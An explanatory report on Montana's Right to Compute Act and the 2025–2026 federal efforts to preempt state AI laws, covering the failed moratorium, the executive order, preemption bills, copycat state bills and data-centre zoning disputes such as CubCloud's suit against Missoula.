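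Experts disagreed about whether laws of this kind would survive the moratorium. MultiState expected laws guiding agencies' own use of AI to survive. Cantwell's summary concluded that states could keep rules for AI they developed themselves but not for AI they bought. IAPP called the intended effect "less clear".

The House text supported Cantwell's reading. It had no exception for a government's own use of AI, most of which comes from companies that sell across state lines, and HB 178 has no criminal penalties. But the moratorium would have banned only enforcement, so Montana's agencies could have kept reviewing AI recommendations and labelling chatbots by choice. The state might have been unable to make an unwilling agency comply, or to stop a city from using a commercial AI system to watch its parks.

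Under Cruz's June version, if Montana had accepted some of the new broadband money and then enforced HB 178 against that city, the Commerce Department could have adopted Cantwell's reading and tried to take back the state's whole broadband award.

Cantwell's list of laws at risk includes two Montana laws, but not HB 178 or the Right to Compute Act. One lets candidates and parties sue over deceptive election deepfakes that carry no disclosure, and authorises civil penalties. The other is the state's privacy law, which Zolnikov wrote. The moratorium would have frozen that law's right to opt out of automated profiling and its required risk assessments, where either applied to AI. It would therefore have weakened Montana's protections for candidates and consumers more than its limits on its own government.

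### Why some wanted a state right and a federal ban

A state right-to-compute law cannot end the patchwork of state AI laws. Montana's Act limits only state and local government in Montana, so a Billings company that sells hiring software to an employer in Denver must still meet Colorado's rules. If every state passed the same act, there would probably be fewer AI rules, but they would still differ, because each state's courts would decide which restrictions were "demonstrably necessary" and each legislature could make exceptions.

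The moratorium would have applied in all fifty states, but it was cruder than Montana's law. Montana's law allows restrictions that the government can justify, while the House text would have blocked states' civil AI rules regardless of the evidence for them. The moratorium would also have expired after ten years, left federal rules in place, and done nothing for people whose computing is unrelated to AI, such as Montana's bitcoin miners. A person could therefore support both measures, or support Montana's law and oppose the moratorium because only Montana's law requires evidence for a restriction.

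Some of the Act's admirers also wanted a federal moratorium. Lee and Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, recommended Montana's law to other legislatures in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, but added that such laws "do not negate the need for a federal moratorium".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gave the fullest argument for a national rule at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on September 18, 2025. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he argued that the Constitution gives Congress the job of keeping trade between states open, and that AI products become cheaper and more useful as more people use them. He rejected the usual argument that states serve as laboratories for policy, writing that when California or New York adopts a strict rule, companies follow it everywhere, so other states lose the chance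 to try a lighter one.

By then the moratorium had failed, and Thierer suggested either another moratorium or a law that preempted particular kinds of state rules. In such a law, he wanted Congress to take over the regulation of frontier models, partly because state officials lack access to classified intelligence. He also wanted it to block state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. States would keep their general laws against fraud and discrimination and would still set AI policy for schools, policing and elections.

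Thierer's argument about large states is strongest for frontier models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training affects users in Montana too. The argument is weaker for many of the laws the moratorium would have frozen. Montana's rule on election deepfakes, for example, does not force anyone to change an advertisement in Ohio. The narrower preemption Thierer proposed in September fits his argument better than the House text did.

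Business leaders from Montana, Idaho and Washington made a more local case in a letter to Congress supporting the moratorium. According to Western Montana News' *Mountain West Leaders to Congress*, the signers included a vice president of Cerium Networks, a technology services company with offices in Billings and Helena. They wrote that "What's permissible AI use in Montana may violate Washington state law", and that only the largest companies could afford to keep track of dozens of sets of rules. The article used the Right to Compute Act to illustrate the point, but it did not attribute that example to the letter or identify a Washington law that had caused problems for a Montana business. The two enacted Washington laws on Cantwell's list concern fake intimate images and election deepfakes and affect few farms or network installers, so the letter was more convincing as a forecast than as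 an account of costs companies already faced.

### The case for leaving AI to the states

Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. By Inside Privacy's count, opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. According to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*, the attorneys general and other opponents succeeded by arguing that the moratorium would weaken consumer protection and infringe state sovereignty.

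Republican lawmakers from six states developed both arguments at a press conference on June 26, five days before the vote. *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement* (Swift and Whitford, 2025) reported that they cited Congress's failure to pass a general privacy law or to update Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina representative whose teenage son killed himself after extortion on Instagram, said Congress had had 29 years to protect children online and had not made it a priority. Louis Blessing, an Ohio state senator, believed the proposal came from technology companies that wanted no regulation.

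Critics also argued that local officials are often the first to hear about harm from AI, because people encounter it in schools, workplaces and housing offices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* attributes this view to groups such as EPIC. It is a good reason to let states act early, but companies would still need a way to comply with early actions by fifty states.

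The lawmakers also said that the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) developed a similar constitutional objection to a ban on state rules that put no federal rules in their place. The objection is legally uncertain. Congress can override state rules on interstate business, but in 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalise sports betting, because it gave orders to the states instead of regulating private conduct. The same decision accepted the Airline Deregulation Act, which gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. A court could have treated the House text like either law, since it gave orders to the states but would have protected AI companies.

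Politically, the lack of federal rules was a stronger argument against the moratorium. The bill contained no national standard, although supporters described the moratorium as a way to get one. For up to ten years, companies would have faced existing general laws, criminal laws and any laws Congress later passed.

### Montana's politicians and the Frontier Institute

Republican state senator Barry Usher spoke for Montana at the June 26 press conference. MacKenzie's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticised the right-to-compute idea, lists him among the participants. It quotes Usher's objection that Montana was trying to bring internet access to people spread over a very large state, and that tying broadband money to AI policy was "the wrong way for the feds to control" state decisions.

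Usher, like every other state senator, had also voted for the Right to Compute Act. Legislators could therefore support limits on Montana's own power to regulate AI without supporting Congress's imposing them. The state's two US senators did not vote to keep the moratorium in the final vote either, but their votes are weak evidence of their views, for the same reason that Cruz's is.

Zolnikov's position is harder to establish. He had complained to Pluribus News about "very bad AI legislation" in other states, which was the moratorium's main target. But he was also one of the lawmakers who introduced HB 178 with Representative Braxton Mitchell, and the moratorium threatened part of his privacy law. Shapiro's *Big Beautiful Bill Would Block State AI Regulation for 10 Years*, written with help from ChatGPT, attributes criticism of the moratorium to both men. It does not give original sources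 for most of its quotations, and it misnumbers Mitchell's bill, so it is not reliable evidence of what either man thought.

The Frontier Institute has no known statement for or against the moratorium, although one may exist. The published description of Frazier and Cotton (2026), a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview with the institute's founder, covers the Act and why other states might copy it, but does not mention preemption. Thierer and other national allies supported federal action, but that is not evidence of the institute's own view. The institute campaigns for less regulation, so it might have welcomed the moratorium, but it might also have disliked a federal order to the states.

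### How much the Montana law mattered in Washington

The only clear example of the Act being cited in Congress during these months is a sentence near the end of Thierer's nine-page statement, which says that states "might also consider" a law like Montana's. He listed this among the things states could still do after Congress had taken over the most important questions. Floor speeches and other testimony may contain more references, but neither side made the Act a central example.

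National think tanks gave Montana's law more attention, mostly as a model for other states. Besides R Street and the Center for Data Innovation, the James Madison Institute in Florida presented it in autumn 2025 as an alternative to the approach of California and New York.

The Act was an awkward example for both sides in Congress. Supporters of preemption needed examples of states regulating too much, and Colorado and California were better ones than Montana, which had limited its own regulation. Montana's deepfake and privacy laws were more useful than the Act to opponents, who needed examples of laws that protected people from AI.

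## New federal attempts, copies in other states and the first lawsuit, December 2025 to December 2026

On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at many of the same state laws. By then Congress had also declined to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

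### What the order directs

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes three complaints about state AI laws. It argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some laws push ideological bias into AI models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state. Colorado's AI Act is its example of the second. It then gives instructions to federal officials:

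- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or that force companies to disclose information in ways the Constitution forbids.
- The Commerce Department must also make the listed states ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own grants.
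- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require altered outputs.
- Two White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws conflicting with the order's policy.

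The broadband condition revives Senator Cruz's idea from June 2025 on a smaller scale. It applies to "non-deployment" funds, money for purposes other than building connections, and only as far as existing federal law allows. Congress never passed Cruz's version, so the Commerce Department needs authority from the statute that created the program to withhold the money.

### What an order can do to state law

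A president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but cannot cancel a state law. Ropes & Gray explains that the order does not itself preempt state law because it is neither a statute nor a regulation issued under one. Even where a federal law overrides a state law, companies must obey the state law until a court rules against it.

Preemption can come before a court in several ways. A company can raise it as a defence when a state sues, or sue the responsible state official first, as xAI did in Colorado on other constitutional grounds. Another state can also sue. The federal government can support any of these cases or bring its own.

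The government would have difficulty overturning state AI laws in court. The US Supreme Court recently held that a state rule is not invalid merely because it has effects beyond the state's borders, and most state AI laws treat local and outside companies alike. States have enforced their own consumer laws alongside the FTC's for decades, so it is hard to argue that the federal ban on deception displaces them. By the order's own account, no national standard for AI exists yet, so the government would also struggle to show that a state law conflicts with one.

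Progress was slow in the following months. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). In mid-June, Fortune (2026) found no indication that the White House had challenged a state AI law in court or withheld money under the order. The Justice Department had by then joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but on grounds that did not depend on preemption. The FTC had 90 days to produce its statement but was still collecting comments on a draft in July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at companies that steer a system's outputs towards undisclosed goals, such as an ideological agenda, instead of what users asked for. Such a statement sets out an agency's interpretation of the law, which judges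 do not have to follow.

### How the order treats laws like Montana's

The order offers very little to states that favour AI. The Commerce Department "may additionally identify" state laws that promote AI innovation, and Montana's Right to Compute Act would be an obvious candidate, but being listed has no effect. A state gets no extra money for having such a law, and the law does not offset an "onerous" one, so Montana could in principle also appear on the list of states with onerous laws.

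The bill that the order told White House advisers to draft may not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". HB 178, Montana's law limiting government use of AI, would therefore be safer under this bill than it would have been under the moratorium. The exceptions bind only the bill's drafters, so the task force can still sue over a law in any of the three categories.

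The exception for data centres matters most for Montana. Apart from general permitting changes, the administration was prepared to let states decide how far their cities and counties could restrict data centres, and Montana's legislature had already decided that in the Right to Compute Act.

### Preemption in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. Most of Colorado's rules for employers and lenders would have stayed in force. The bill would have preempted California's SB 53 and the frontier safety laws in New York and Illinois,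 although state attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards that replaced them.

The strongest objection to the 2025 moratorium was that it put nothing in place of the laws it blocked. The draft would have addressed this by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violations. This was close to what Adam Thierer had asked Congress to do about frontier models.

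Groups that favour AI safeguards opposed it anyway. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". He worried that states could not respond if AI development produced a new harm during the three years. Trahan's office had already argued in a document that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards belonged at the federal level. Within days, leading members of both parties had severely criticised the draft, according to Fortune.

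On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan offered a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors still presented as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December, Trahan had revised it and there were two stronger proposals, a draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

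None of these bills has become law. If one did, developers would have to meet both the federal standard and any stricter state rules. That would satisfy critics such as Carson, but it would preserve the patchwork of state laws, which was the main reason supporters gave for wanting federal preemption.

### Copies of the Montana law

A state that wants fewer AI rules can still limit its own rules. The American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has a model right-to-compute bill, a draft law for legislators in many states to copy. Legislators have introduced right-to-compute bills in Ohio (HB 392), New Hampshire (HB 1124), South Carolina (H 4657) and Virginia (HB 1521).

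Montana's deepfake provision is limited to people who distribute deepfakes. Ohio's bill lacks that limit, as the Reason Foundation complained, so Ohio could more easily defend a rule against the company whose model produced a deepfake.

New Hampshire's House killed the state's earlier attempt, a constitutional amendment called CACR 6. An amendment there needs approval from three-fifths of each chamber and then two-thirds of the voters. An ordinary bill like HB 1124 needs only simple majorities and the governor's signature, but the next legislature can repeal it by the same process.

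Supporters of these bills want government to produce evidence before it restricts a technology. The usual objection, that the bills disable local government, has some force because they would bind cities and counties but not later legislatures. Local officials would therefore lose the most power, although they had written few of the AI rules that supporters complained about. They do control land, and a data centre needs a lot of it. Supporters can answer that cities and counties get their powers from the state, and that a town's hostility to a business is a poor reason for keeping it out.

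### Data centres in Yellowstone and Missoula counties

Montana offers a test of that objection. In August 2025, four months after Gianforte signed the Act, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview in Yellowstone County. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) describes residents filling county meetings to object to the project's effect on water and energy prices. More than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of the county's voters to approve any data centre.

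The commissioners did not know whether they could regulate the project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," Mark Morse, who chairs the commission, told Vanderby in September 2026. The Act gave them reason to worry, particularly about the petition. The Act requires a restriction to be demonstrably necessary, but a public vote can block a data centre without anyone giving a reason.

The county also faced a legal obstacle that would remain even if the legislature repealed the Right to Compute Act. News From The States reported that the commissioners voted unanimously to ask a court whether a proposed citizens' ordinance on data centres was legal. Its legality was in doubt because the Montana Supreme Court had recently rejected a citizens' initiative on wind farms, in *Treasure County v. Edlund*, on the grounds that it went beyond counties' zoning powers.

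Organisers then tried a different initiative, which would make the county disclose its employees' communications with anyone in the data centre industry. Tollefson (2026) reported in October, in *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*, that the county had sued over that one as well. Requiring the county to disclose its own communications does not restrict anyone's use of a computer, so the Act should have little to do with that case.

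Officials around Missoula, in the west of the state, were less hesitant. In July 2026 the county commissioners voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on data centre proposals (Amestoy, 2026, *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*). In November they accepted a study of data centres' impacts and told staff to draft new zoning rules on environmental and public safety effects (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). The Act has made some local officials cautious but has not stopped others from acting. Those who act risk a lawsuit, and the city of Missoula was soon sued.

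### CubCloud's lawsuit

The city began revising its own zoning code shortly after the county's pause, Volheim reported in September (*City of Missoula looking to amend zoning code*, 2026). The old rules allowed a data centre if it took up less than half of a facility. CubCloud AI, a local company, complied because it used about 20 percent of its space for computing, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The new ordinance defines a data centre by how a business uses its equipment, regardless of the share of floor space. City staff described this as closing a "loophole", according to Weiss (*Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026).

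MATR dates the amendment to 2025, but Weiss and Volheim (2026), in *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*, both reported in November that the council had passed it in October 2026.

CubCloud sued the city on November 4, 2026. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reported the company's claim that the new rules prevent it from expanding, serve no compelling government interest and are not narrowly tailored. Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market group in Arizona that represents CubCloud, argued that the city targets data centres because it considers them "the wrong type of business". In his view, an ordinance that covers a business like CubCloud cannot be narrowly aimed at noise, light or pollution.

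The Goldwater Institute took the case through the Big Sky Legal Project, which it runs with the Frontier Institute. The project offers free representation to people in disputes with government over property, earning a living or education, and gives priority to cases that could set a precedent, according to Western Montana News' *New Legal Project Offers Free Constitutional Representation for Montanans*. The think tank that campaigned for the Act is therefore also helping to enforce it. CubCloud suits that purpose well because it is a local firm that followed the old rules, and a judge may find it more sympathetic than the developer of a 5,000-acre site.

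Missoula's city attorney, Ryan Sudbury, said the city would defend the zoning change once CubCloud formally served it with the suit. As of November 10, the city had not yet responded in court. Kristen Jordan, a city council member, was preparing to propose a two-year moratorium on data centres in heavy industrial zones. Fairbanks describes the ordinance as already blocking data centre development within the city limits, so Jordan's proposal would add little unless the ordinance still allows some data centres in those zones. Whether it does could affect how a court judges the ordinance.

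### What the case could settle

The Act's definition of a government entity includes counties, cities and towns, so the Act binds Missoula. The court may first have to decide whether a company can sue a city under the Act.

The court would then have to decide whether zoning restricts computing. Missoula can argue that it regulates land, and that CubCloud may own as many servers as it likes and run them elsewhere. This argument would have been stronger under the old rule, which measured floor space. The new rule depends on what the equipment does, so it looks much more like a rule about computing. The city could also argue that the Act's ambiguous wording requires CubCloud to show first that the ordinance infringes its property or expression rights. That would be hard for CubCloud, because US courts have generally upheld ordinary zoning against property claims since the 1920s.

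A broad ruling for CubCloud on this point would affect far more than data centres. Nearly every business uses computers, so any rule that keeps offices off a residential street also restricts where people can use computers. A court could avoid this result by limiting the Act to rules that single out computing. The Act would still cover Missoula's rule.

The Act's exception for nuisances from data centres covers "preventing" them as well as stopping them, which suggests that a city can act before a data centre disturbs its neighbours. But whether something is a nuisance normally depends on the facts of one site, such as how loud the cooling fans are and how close the nearest house is. Missoula would want the court to accept that data centres as a class are likely enough to become nuisances. CubCloud would want it to require evidence about particular facilities, perhaps including its own. The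 complaints in Broadview about energy prices fit the exception badly on either reading, because a higher electricity bill does not interfere with a neighbour's land. A county that relied on energy prices would have to persuade a court to recognise another compelling interest.

Missoula is probably most vulnerable on narrow tailoring, because zoning excludes a type of business from an area without examining each one. CubCloud can point to several less restrictive rules, such as limiting noise at the property line, requiring a minimum distance from homes, capping electricity or water use, or reviewing large projects one at a time. The city also has to explain what was wrong with its previous rule.

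It can answer that last point. The old rule would have allowed servers to fill 49 percent of a building's floor space, which is a few rooms in a small workshop but 49,000 square feet in a 100,000-square-foot warehouse. The share of floor space is a poor guide to noise or power use, so the staff had reason to speak of a loophole. But this argument supports a limit on a data centre's absolute size or effects, and such a limit might well have spared CubCloud.

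The county may be in a better position than the city when it writes its permanent rules, because it can tie each rule to a finding in its study. Its one-year moratorium is harder to defend, since it stopped every proposal before the commissioners had accepted any findings. A court might still allow a short pause to gather the evidence the Act requires local governments to have.
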